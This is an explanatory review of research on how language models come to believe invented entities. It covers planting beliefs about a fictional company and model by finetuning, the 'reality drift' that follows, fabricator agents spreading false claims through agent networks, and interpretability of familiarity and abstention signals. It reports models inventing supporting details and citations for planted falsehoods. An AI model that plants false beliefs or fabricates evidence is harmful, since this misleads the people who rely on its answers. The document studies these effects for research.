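Nutter and colleagues trained models on documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI model, PRISM-4. They made four sets of documents, each giving PRISM-4 a different habit, and trained a separate model on each set. They asked these models about the planted entities, 50 real entities, 49 fictional ones and 47 made-up ones. The made-up names included Orrenhaus Labs, Brindlemoor and the Treaty of Vellmoor, none of which appeared in the documents. The researchers searched the web for every made-up name and found no matching entity.

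They scored each name X with their "real or fictional" question:

b(X) = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)].

For example, if "real" has a probability of 0.01 and "fictional" 0.03, b is 0.25. For continuations of more than one token, they first took the nth root of the probability, where n is the number of tokens, so that longer answers were not at a disadvantage. They averaged b over seven wordings and several system prompts. The gap between the averages for real and made-up names measures how well the model distinguishes them. Reality drift is the amount by which training shrinks that gap.

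The training planted the intended belief in Qwen3-14B, but it also narrowed the gap between real and made-up names from 87 to 31 percentage points. It even affected fiction the model had known well. The probability the model gave to the Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3 to 53 per cent, and the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

For a subset of the names, the models' average belief in made-up entities rose from 6 to 60 per cent, while their belief in real ones stayed at about 91 per cent.

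The scores may partly reflect a habit of answering "real" rather than belief. Nutter and colleagues found that on four of the seven wordings, "real" and "fictional" together typically had a probability below 5 per cent in the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The score could therefore come from a small and unrepresentative part of the model's possible answers. To check, they let the models write replies and had another model judge whether each reply treated the entity as real. Excluding unclear replies, the models treated made-up names as real 58 per cent of the time, nearly the same as the probability score. For fictional names the figure was 30 per cent, well below the probability score of 53 per cent. The scores for Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation therefore probably overstate how often the model would say they exist.

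The written replies still answered the same leading question, so the model may have been more inclined to say "real" about any name. That would narrow the gap between real and made-up names, because real names already score close to 100 per cent and have little room to rise. As a separate check, Nutter and colleagues trained truth probes on the unmodified model with statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, then applied them to statements that the entities exist. On this measure, the gap fell from 30 to 10 points.

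The probe readings agree with the main result about the size of the loss but not about its form. Real entities fell from 76 to 60 per cent, while made-up ones rose only from 45 to 50. Part of the fall may be due to the probes becoming less accurate, since they also became somewhat worse at classifying ordinary true and false statements after the training. The evidence for reality drift is therefore strongest for direct assertion. Nutter and colleagues did not test whether a drifted model would act on the existence of Orrenhaus Labs, for example by planning a visit there.

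The starting gap of 87 points also somewhat overstates how well the unmodified models separated real from unreal names, because Nutter and colleagues kept only wordings on which those models did this well and dropped five names that one of the models misjudged.

### Training the base model instead

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents were damaging what the model had learned in post-training. Ideally, one would train the base model on the documents and then repeat post-training, but that is expensive. Their cheaper substitute, called grafting, learns the change Δ on the base model and adds it to the finished assistant:

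θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

The grafted model is the base model plus the changes from training on the documents and the changes from post-training, with each set of changes learned separately. This is only an approximation, because real post-training would have started from a model already trained on the documents.

The results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over the four sets of documents, were:

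| Measure | Unmodified | Trained as an assistant | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in planted entities | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Gap between real and made-up names | 87 points | 31 points | 70 points |
| Gap between real and fictional names | 85 points | 39 points | 63 points |
| Gap between real and made-up names, by truth probe | 30 points | 10 points | 19 points |
| Belief in the Tyrell Corporation | 3% | 53% | 18% |
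| Belief in Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |

Grafting planted the belief at least as firmly and avoided about two thirds of the drift on made-up names. Llama 3.3 70B gave a similar result. On the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), grafting avoided only 37 per cent of the drift in a single training run.

Two further experiments support the idea that the order of training matters. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters at several stages of post-training, using the open OLMo 3 models. When applied to the final assistant, the adapter trained before post-training reduced the gap between real and made-up names only from 72 to 70 points. Adapters trained at later stages reduced it to between 42 and 49.

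They also ran the compute-intensive procedure once, training a Qwen3-14B base model on the documents and then giving it a shortened form of post-training. This model believed in the planted entities, but its belief in made-up names was only 5 points above that of a comparison model. This result is the most informative about the cause of the drift. A model can evidently learn that one unfamiliar company exists without becoming much more credulous about others, so planting a belief does not necessarily cause the drift. Grafting avoided only 34 per cent of the drift here, less than in the main experiment.

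Another, simpler precaution is to start each document with a tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used. With the tag, belief in made-up names after ordinary fine-tuning was 28 per cent instead of 59. The tag may teach the model to treat the documents as a separate kind of text. But it also weakened the habits the documents were supposed to teach, so the model may have learned less from them overall.

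The content of the documents may matter as well. The gap between real and made-up names fell by 56 points when Nutter and colleagues planted the invented company, and by 20 when they planted five false claims instead. The training also differed in other ways, so this only hints that documents full of invented names do more damage.

### A second measurement, and signs of disbelief inside the model

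Sutradhar and Roger found reality drift in the smaller Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim, and then asked about invented names, each paired with a real thing of the same kind, such as "orrenite" with the mineral olivine and "Ondari River" with the Irrawaddy River. The models' average probability that the invented things were real rose from 1 to 34 per cent. For famous fiction it rose from 0.2 to 6 per cent, far less than Nutter and colleagues saw. Many of the claims concerned real people, places and companies, which may be one reason for the difference.

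They mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every claim, so they trained one model on documents about roughly a thousand claims. Each document followed a system prompt that contained its claim in a marked field. Afterwards, they could write a new claim in the field and the model would often treat it as its own knowledge. This model gave invented names a 12 per cent chance of being real, so it drifted less than the models trained on a single claim. The training data also included ordinary questions with the unmodified model's answers, and with the field empty or missing. These probably helped to preserve the model's other beliefs.

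To test whether the models internally treated the claims as false, Sutradhar and Roger counted words such as "false" among the ten highest-ranked tokens at each middle layer. Just after a false claim in the marked field, the unmodified model averaged 0.53 such words per layer, compared with 0.01 after a true claim. A model trained on that false claim also averaged 0.01 after it, but averaged 0.32 after false claims used to train other copies. Training had removed the signs of disbelief for the claim it targeted but left many of them for the others.

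In the model that reads claims from its prompt, these signs almost disappeared for any false claim in the field. The same training also lowered the count for ordinary false statements outside the field, from 1.74 to about a fifth of that, so the model may have come to believe the claims, or it may have stopped producing a signal that the researchers could read. A behavioural test partly helps to distinguish these explanations. After two rebuttals from a user, the model still held the false claim in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the unmodified model. However, it was no more likely to keep the claims with the lowest counts than the others.

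### The details that models add

Models that accept a planted claim often invent supporting details, whereas in the mall experiments the researchers supplied the details that made the story personal. One of the claims in Sutradhar and Roger's collection was that the boundary between the Earth's crust and mantle deepens because of the "Steinmann thermal compression effect", which does not exist. When they asked a version of OLMo 2 7B for a technical report on the boundary, it named Hermann Steinmann as the effect's discoverer, dated his theory to 1909, and cited confirmation by an "Array Moho Reference Experiment" that ran from 1996 to 2006. It gave a rate of 1.2 kilometres per thousand years, but its conclusion predicted 1.2 kilometres in the next hundred years.

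The prompt supplied only the effect's name and the claimed deepening of two to three kilometres. The rest resembles what a report about a real effect would contain. The details do not show that the model first found evidence that the effect exists, and the contradictory rates suggest that it was filling in a familiar kind of text.

Details can also protect a claim from contrary evidence. The same model was given a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question cited Apple's own history page, which places the founding in Cupertino in 1976, the model invented a 2006 rebranding campaign that it said had misled people about where the company began. A reader who tries to correct such a model may therefore get a new false claim for each objection.

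### False beliefs among groups of agents

Other speakers can plant a belief in a model without any training, by supplying evidence for it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from 2026 in which paid services published promotional articles about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

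They reproduced the process with agents, which are language models that can act over many steps, here by searching, writing and keeping notes. In a typical group of six, one agent, the fabricator, was told to promote a false claim, and the other five had to judge it. Each of the 540 claims was that an invented entity belonged to some category. In each round, every agent searched a small simulated web, read messages from its neighbours, and accepted, rejected or remained uncertain about the claim. It then updated its private memory. The fabricator published a supporting article each round, as did any other agent that had accepted the claim.

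Asked about the claims alone, the models accepted almost none. After ten rounds, acceptance was far higher:

| Model | Accepted when asked alone | Accepted after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

Some of this acceptance is reasonable. New products appear all the time, and an agent that finds several articles about one, and none disputing it, has grounds to think it exists. The simulated web did not mention the invented entities before the fabricator began, and that absence was the only evidence against a claim. But missing information does not justify accepting impossible claims, and the Qwen models accepted 82 per cent of the claims that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible, compared with 98 per cent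 of the most plausible. They accepted 72 per cent even in mathematics, where a model could often work out that a claim fails.

One fabricator was enough to bring acceptance to 83 per cent, and five among ten agents raised it only to 89 per cent. Acceptance also stayed high when the other agents could not publish anything, so the effect did not depend on convinced agents adding more articles.

Yu and colleagues then removed the fabricator after five rounds. By round ten, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility in both models tested. The models' weights had not changed, but the articles and the agents' private memories remained as evidence that the agents kept consulting. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues planted beliefs by training, and a model carries those beliefs even into an empty conversation.

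Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, examined a related problem, but with real questions that have known answers. They first put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to a model alone. Then they had other agents argue for a plausible wrong answer and asked again. Their main measure is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong:

σ = (correct alone and wrong after discussion) / (correct alone).

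In some groups the agents simply agreed with one another. In others they had roles: one introduced the wrong answer, another added invented details, a third stressed the consensus, a fourth spoke as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt before giving in. The roles usually made the group more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 15 per cent of its correct answers when the agents simply agreed and 35 per cent when they played roles.

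To test persistence, Xu and colleagues had the model summarise the discussion, then asked the question again, showing it only the summary. With groups that simply agreed, GPT-5's σ fell from 27 to 3 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell only from 53 to 49, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 62 to 85. The figures for groups with roles are less trustworthy. For GPT-5, they report a σ of 1.7 per cent and an overall error rate of 39 per cent. But GPT-5 had answered only 18 per cent of the questions wrongly on its own, so with a σ that low, its overall error rate should be at most about 19 per cent.

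### What reduced the effect

Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's σ with instructions alone. They told the model to settle on an answer from its own knowledge first and to demand good reasons for changing it. σ fell from 46 to 18 per cent with simple agreement, and from 56 to 17 per cent with roles.

Similar advice had little effect in the study by Yu and colleagues, where a reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance of invented entities from 84 to 80 per cent. The studies used different models and wordings, but the difference in results may also come from the kinds of question asked. A model that has stored the correct answer can compare the group's claim with it. When a product or person is invented, the model has no stored fact that contradicts the articles, and the only warning sign is that the name is unfamiliar.

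Specific corrections worked better for invented entities. Yu and colleagues waited until the claim had spread and the fabricator had gone, then added articles refuting it to the simulated web. Acceptance fell to 57 per cent. Sending the correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28 per cent. Psychologists similarly debrief participants by telling them the truth at the end of a study, and *Unringing the bell*, a follow-up to a later version of the mall experiment, reports that this debriefing succeeded. Such corrections work only when someone already knows which claim is false.

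Training can make a model harder to persuade, but it may also make the model reject correct answers from others. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting a misleading group, and its σ for groups with roles fell from 99 to 18 per cent. But when the other agents argued for the correct answer, the fine-tuned model switched to a wrong one on 38.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples in which the group was right cut that figure to 1.1 per cent, while σ for misleading groups rose only slightly, to 21.5 per cent.

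## How a model judges whether it knows a name

A model that could detect unfamiliar names and abstain from answering questions about them would avoid many false beliefs about invented things. People make a similar judgment when they decide whether to keep searching their memory.

### The feeling of knowing in people

In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they could not recall an answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognise it, and later gave them a multiple-choice test on the same questions. People chose the right answer considerably more often when they had felt they would recognise it, though they also recognised some answers they thought they did not know.

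Hart suggested that people have a memory monitor that can check whether an answer is stored before they retrieve it. In this view, which psychologists call the direct-access account, the feeling of knowing comes directly from the stored answer.

Later researchers argued that the feeling of knowing an answer comes from the question. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter gave people two-digit arithmetic problems and less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it. Some problems came up many times, so people learned the answers. Reder and Ritter then kept the numbers from a practised problem but changed the operation. People still tended to choose recall because the numbers were familiar, although they had never seen the answer to the new problem.

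Janet Metcalfe, Bennett Schwartz and Scott Joaquim found the same thing with word pairs in 1993. People had more trouble recalling the right partner for a cue word if it had appeared twice with different partners than if it had appeared twice with the same one, but their feelings of knowing were about equally high in both cases. These results support the cue-familiarity account, in which people base their feelings of knowing on how familiar the question seems.

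Asher Koriat's accessibility account, also from 1993, bases the feeling of knowing on what comes to mind during the search. Koriat had people memorise short strings of letters, then asked them to recall as many letters as they could and rate their feeling of knowing. The ratings rose with the number of letters people produced, whether those letters were right or wrong. On this account, people cannot directly tell correct fragments from wrong ones, and the feeling is usually accurate only because most of what comes to mind is correct. Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot later combined the two ideas, proposing that familiarity determines whether people search at all and that the fragments they find then influence the feeling.

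A question with no answer is a good way to distinguish the three accounts. One example is who won the "Battle for Wagner", an invented event in Jung and Gonen's collection.

| Account | What causes the feeling | Prediction for the invented battle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The answer is in memory | No feeling, because there is no answer to detect |
| Cue familiarity | The question seems familiar | Some feeling, because "battle" and "Wagner" are both familiar |
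| Accessibility | Information comes to mind | More feeling if the question brings up related facts, such as the winners of real battles |

All three accounts predict little feeling for a name made of nonsense syllables. They differ on names built from familiar parts.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a comparable signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They had the model complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

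They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on the last token of a name. For each feature they calculated a separation score,

s = f_known − f_unknown,

where f_known is the share of known names on which the feature is active and f_unknown is the share of unknown names. A feature active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a general signal, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's worst score across the four categories and chose the feature whose worst score was highest. They found the unknown-name feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers.

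The known-name feature was active for Michael Jordan and the song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". These examples count against the simplest version of cue familiarity, in which a name seems familiar because its parts do. "Turquoise" and "submarine" are ordinary words, but the unknown-name feature responded to the unfamiliar combination.

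To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model abstain on nearly all of them. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made the model abstain slightly less often. It also led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, when it would otherwise have abstained. When the researchers altered the weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction, the model abstained much less often.

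The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which has not yet learned to decline to answer questions as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that post-training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. Such a signal is also useful to a base model for predicting text, because the model can continue a sentence about a famous player with specific facts it has learned but has to guess when the player is unknown.

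The signal also seems to affect whether the model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. When Gemma 2 recalls a fact, early heads gather the tokens of a name into the vector at its last token. Later heads read facts from that vector and move them to the position where the model will write its answer. These heads attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction made them attend less even to a known name, and adding the known-name direction had the opposite effect. The changes were subtler in the larger Gemma 2 9B.

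This resembles Koriat and Levy-Sadot's first step, in which a quick judgment of familiarity controls whether a search begins. People can choose to search for longer, but a transformer passes each token through the same number of layers however familiar the name is.

### A default that known names switch off

Another experiment tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model completed it with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. It had equally little information about him both times, but only the chat made it act as an assistant.

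Researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model began its reply. One group of features pushed it towards naming a sport. A second group, linked to being unable to answer, pushed it towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activated this second group, so it was on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further, and these also seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared.

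For Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model said "basketball". Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) describe this mechanism in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* as a default refusal circuit that switches off when the model recognises a name. The model therefore does not need to detect its own ignorance, because it abstains unless something else stops it.

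People may use a similar shortcut. Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey reported in 1981 that people say "don't know" faster when they recall nothing relevant to a question than when they know something related that does not answer it.

The researchers then changed the features directly. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline to answer the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, so the circuit explains only part of the behaviour.

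A partly familiar name can switch off the model's default of abstaining by mistake. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, Claude said it could not confidently name a paper. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model abstain.

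The title was a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning. The model had learned enough about him for his name to seem known, but had not retrieved one of his papers. Reder and Ritter's participants made much the same mistake with familiar numbers. Koriat's account also fits, because a wrong but related title was available to strengthen the impression of knowledge. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the model had both a familiar name and an available guess.

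### Whether models normally use these features

Steering shows what happens when an experimenter changes a feature, which may differ from what the feature does in an unmodified model. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as long as the residual stream vector. A change that large may trigger processes that the feature's usual values would not.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this by giving features only values that occur on ordinary prompts. They paired a question about a known name with a matched question about an unknown one. In an installation test, they copied the feature's value from the unknown-name prompt into the known-name prompt and measured how much abstention increased:

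ρ = (increase in abstention after copying) / (ordinary difference in abstention between the two prompts).

If a model abstained on 20 per cent of known names and 70 per cent of unknown ones, the ordinary difference would be 50 percentage points. If copying the value from unknown names to known ones raised abstention on known names from 20 to 25 per cent, ρ would be 0.1, because the 5-point rise is a tenth of the ordinary difference. A removal test copied the value from known names to unknown ones to measure how much abstention fell.

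Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect of the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B. But at ordinary values the feature hardly changed whether the model abstained, and installing either of the published features transferred only a small fraction of the difference between known and unknown names. The tests could detect such effects, because a direction for refusing instructions, which Che and Li fitted separately, did change behaviour at ordinary values.

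They also found that the model answered questions about the same thing more accurately when the prompt used its common name than when it used a rare alias. Setting the known-name feature to its common-name value while the prompt used the alias did not restore the lost accuracy, so the feature's value at that point was evidently not what gave the model access to the facts.

The results differed for a broader direction, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing its value strongly increased abstention, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had the stronger effect. Che and Li note that removing a feature may do little if other components carry the same information, so a weak effect does not prove that the model doesn't use the feature.

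Their findings considerably weaken the claim that one feature decides whether Gemma abstains. A signal for known and unknown names still exists, and changing it can control the model, but it is probably spread over more of the residual stream than the published features capture. Che and Li also cite two other 2026 papers that complicate the original picture. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the one that steers refusal. In a replication on a Qwen model, Vicentino found that steering single features did not help the model match its confidence to its accuracy.

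### Familiarity in degrees

Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into two groups, but a model may have read one name ten times and another ten million times. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether the signal reflects such differences. The test set contained the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, divided into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names of similar length in tokens.

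Brzezinka gave twelve models a question about each name and recorded their activations at the last token of the prompt, before they began to answer. A probe trained on the most popular names and the invented ones gave each name a familiarity score. The table shows the results for the largest model in each of four families. Bielik and PLLuM had extra training on Polish text. The second column gives the share of pairs, one real name and one invented, in which the real name scored higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

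| Model | Real name scored higher | Correlation with page views | Abstained on real names | Abstained on invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 93% | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 90% | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 87% | 0.09 | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 86% | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |

All four models carry information that helps separate real names from invented ones, but only Gemma 4 ever declined to answer. It declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3 per cent of those about real cities, so it seems to have learned particular caution about biographies.

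Some of the separation comes from spelling. A simple classifier given only the letters of the names reached 79 per cent on the same comparison, so the 86 to 93 per cent reached with the model's activations is an improvement of only 7 to 14 percentage points.

The correlations give better evidence that the signal depends on exposure. Brzezinka compared two PLLuM models with the models they were built from, which had not had the extra Polish training. The correlation with page views was higher after that training, rising from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The architecture was the same within each pair, so the added text probably caused the change.

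Bielik 11B's accuracy rose similarly, from 6 per cent for the least viewed names to 68 per cent for the most viewed. Familiarity still helped to predict Bielik's errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and subject, so it was more than a substitute for popularity, although models have also read more facts about popular names.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma 4 using the average difference between its activations for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing 42 well-known athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing the obscure or invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered abstention from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Steering by the same amount in random directions never made the model abstain and often reduced its output to gibberish. But Che and Li's objection applies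 here too, because Brzezinka steered the model throughout its answer and did not keep the signal within its normal range.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how widely language models recognise particular people, found a similar split between models. Many models answered that they did not know people from little-known groups, but rarely gave that answer for famous groups. Other models always produced a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

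### From familiarity to abstention

A model can therefore detect an unfamiliar name and still answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no definitive answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them. They did not test invented names, so their findings concern the decision to abstain more than the recognition of a name.

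They measured a model's preference just before it wrote the first token of its answer:

Δ = (highest score of any token that begins an answer) − (highest score of any token that begins an abstention).

A positive Δ means the model favours answering over abstaining. The sign of Δ matched the model's behaviour in 97.6 per cent of cases. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, Nguyen and colleagues could divide Δ, apart from a small fixed term, into contributions from individual components. For instance, if early components contribute +6 and later ones −3, Δ is +3 and the model answers, even though the later components push towards abstention.

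Δ, the push towards answering, was higher for the answerable question than for the unanswerable one in an average of 81 per cent of pairs. Models still preferred to answer 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Δ grew through the first 80 per cent of a model's layers whether the model eventually answered or abstained. When the model abstained, Δ fell sharply in the remaining layers.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a small set of components, typically about 5 per cent of the total, had the most influence on whether a model answered or abstained. Some of these components promote answering, and others promote abstention. Strengthening the first group up to threefold reduced mistaken abstentions from 32 to 21 per cent, but raised answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 42 per cent. Strengthening the second group had roughly the opposite effect, though models still answered some unanswerable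 questions even when the researchers multiplied that group's output by 1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that signals to abstain arrive late and are often too weak to reverse an earlier commitment to answer. The timing supports this, but the division between components that promote commitment and components that promote abstention is less clear than those labels suggest. Removing the components that supposedly promote commitment made models answer more, with 31.7 per cent of decisions switching from abstention to an answer and 3.4 per cent switching the other way. Nguyen and colleagues selected components by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions, so the "commitment" group also helps a model tell these apart, and models lost much of that ability without it.

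A small classifier trained on the components' contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81 per cent of the time, 12 points more than the models' own preferences did. It also cut mistaken abstentions from 32 to 13 per cent. Training on labelled examples from the same datasets gave it an advantage, but it still improved on the models' decisions by about 7 points on two datasets it had not seen. The models therefore contain some of the information they need to abstain correctly, but it does not affect their choices enough.

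This order differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where abstention was the default and recognition had to override it. The difference may come from the questions, since an unanswerable question can contain many familiar names, which would switch off Claude's default. It may also come from post-training. Brzezinka's results show that some models have no effective tendency to abstain from questions about unfamiliar names.

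In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the information inside the model and its behaviour is extreme. On a set of 3,369 questions, a probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable ones with 97.4 per cent accuracy, counting both kinds equally. But the model abstained on only 24 per cent of the unanswerable questions and on 27 per cent of the answerable ones, so its abstentions had almost nothing to do with whether an answer existed. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's direction than those it abstained on.

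The contrast is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. The answerable questions came from trivia datasets, and some "I don't know" responses from an 8-billion-parameter model may have been correct. The unanswerable questions asked for opinions, predictions or responses to hypothetical cases, which are easy to recognise by their wording. The probe may have learned to distinguish trivia questions from these, and nobody steered the model to test whether it uses the same information.

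Itai and colleagues compared the different reasons a model abstains from answering. To isolate missing knowledge, they took questions about real things and replaced only the name with a fictional one of the same type. They subtracted the average activations for the real versions from those for the fictional versions to get a direction for missing knowledge. They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting each direction in the middle layers changed how often the model abstained for the corresponding reason.

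The directions also affected one another. When asked who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it did not recall such a character. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model named an actress who does not exist. The most effective directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests had a cosine of 0.19. The cosine of two random directions in 2,560 dimensions is usually within about 0.04 of zero, so these two overlap more than chance would explain, but they are mostly separate. Making a model refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it invent more answers.

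### Known fiction and unseen inventions

Models normally treat Harry Potter as fictional even though the name is familiar, so they must also store which familiar names are fictional. A newly invented name is neither familiar nor marked as fictional.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements about fictional and invented entities in 21 models. The fictional statements used names the models had probably read, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. The synthetic statements used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models gave lower probabilities to the key words in the synthetic statements, even when the invented names followed the letter patterns of real or fictional ones. This supports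 the assumption that the synthetic names were less familiar.

They did not ask whether the models recognised the names. Instead, they put 100 statements of one kind before a question about an ordinary true claim, such as the location of a real city, and asked whether that claim was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction whenever a model had accepted the claim without the added statements but no longer accepted it with them:

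retraction rate = (true claims no longer accepted) / (true claims accepted at first).

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, correct within the story | 17% | 29% |
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from real names | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, with letter patterns from fiction | 53% | 67% |

These are median rates across the models. Unfamiliar invented entities disrupted judgments about real things more than well-known fictional ones did. A model that recognises Bikini Bottom can connect it with a cartoon and keep it separate from facts about real cities, but it has no known fiction to connect with Norminsk.

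Another explanation is that a hundred nonsensical statements made "neither" seem a more appropriate answer to whatever came next, and Dies and colleagues counted that answer as a retraction. When they retrained truth probes with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true, the probes rejected fewer than 8 per cent of the true claims they had accepted before. The large effect was therefore mostly in how the models answered. It resembles reality drift, except that the prompt causes the change and the weights stay the same.

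### Existence, frequency or knowledge

The signal could track whether a thing exists, how often its name appeared in training, or how many facts the model learned about it. These are usually correlated, since most famous things exist and the training data contains many facts about them.

Existence is the least likely of the three. Before any steering in Brzezinka's experiment, Gemma 4 abstained on 81 per cent of the obscure real athletes and 64 per cent of the invented ones. With 42 names in each group the difference could be chance, but if the model were detecting existence, it should have abstained more often on the invented athletes. Ferrando and colleagues also classed names as unknown only because the model got facts about them wrong, and many of those names belong to real people and films. A model that seems to detect invented names may just be reacting to names it has rarely seen.

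Frequency has better support, mainly because extra Polish training strengthened the link between familiarity and popularity. That link was weak in Gemma 4 and Qwen3, although their probes still separated real names from invented ones. In those models, the signal may distinguish names that appeared in training from names that did not, with few gradations in between.

Models also represent something about whether they will answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature for uncertainty in a small Gemma model. Among questions the model answered, the feature was more active for a wrong answer than for a correct one in 73 per cent of pairs. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or undetermined facts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how much such signals merely reflect a coming refusal. On one set of questions, a probe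 of a Llama model's activations was 25 percentage points better than the prompt text alone at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. The advantage was still 21 points with refusals excluded, so most of it came from information about which attempted answers would be right.

This could be closer to Hart's direct access than anything in the cue-familiarity experiments, since it concerns the answer as well as the name. But it may also reflect the difficulty of the question, or how strongly one answer stands out from the others, which would fit Koriat's account. A model can have such information and still make the Karpathy error, in which recognition of the name outweighed the lack of an answer.

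The signal that controls abstention on unfamiliar names most resembles cue familiarity. It is available before the model answers, it depends on exposure to the name, and it fails when the name is well known but the requested fact is not. Unlike the feeling that misled Reder and Ritter's participants, it sometimes leads the model to reject new combinations of familiar parts, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

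Researchers could separate the effects of frequency and knowledge by training a model on two sets of invented names. The first set would appear thousands of times in documents that contain almost no information about the names, and the second would appear only often enough for the model to learn several facts about them. If known-name features track frequency, they should respond more to the first set, and the model should invent more facts about those names.

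A check for familiarity would probably help more with "entermolecule chemistry" than with the seahorse emoji. "Seahorse" and "emoji" are both common words, and training data probably includes posts by people who remember seeing a seahorse emoji. A model could have learned a good deal about the emoji from these posts, including what people say it looked like, but none of that would show that Unicode has one.

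## How a question leads a model to accept an invented name

The question "When was entermolecule chemistry first introduced?" takes for granted that the field exists. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Presuppositions are one likely reason that models often answer despite an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar.

### Asking witnesses about "the" broken headlight

Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni tested the effect of a presupposition on 100 students. As Loftus (1975) describes it, the students watched a short film of a multiple-car accident and then filled in a 22-item questionnaire. Three questions asked about things that appeared in the film, and three asked about things that did not. Half of the students read these six questions in the form "Did you see a broken headlight?", and half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" The students who read "the" more often reported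 seeing things that the film had not shown.

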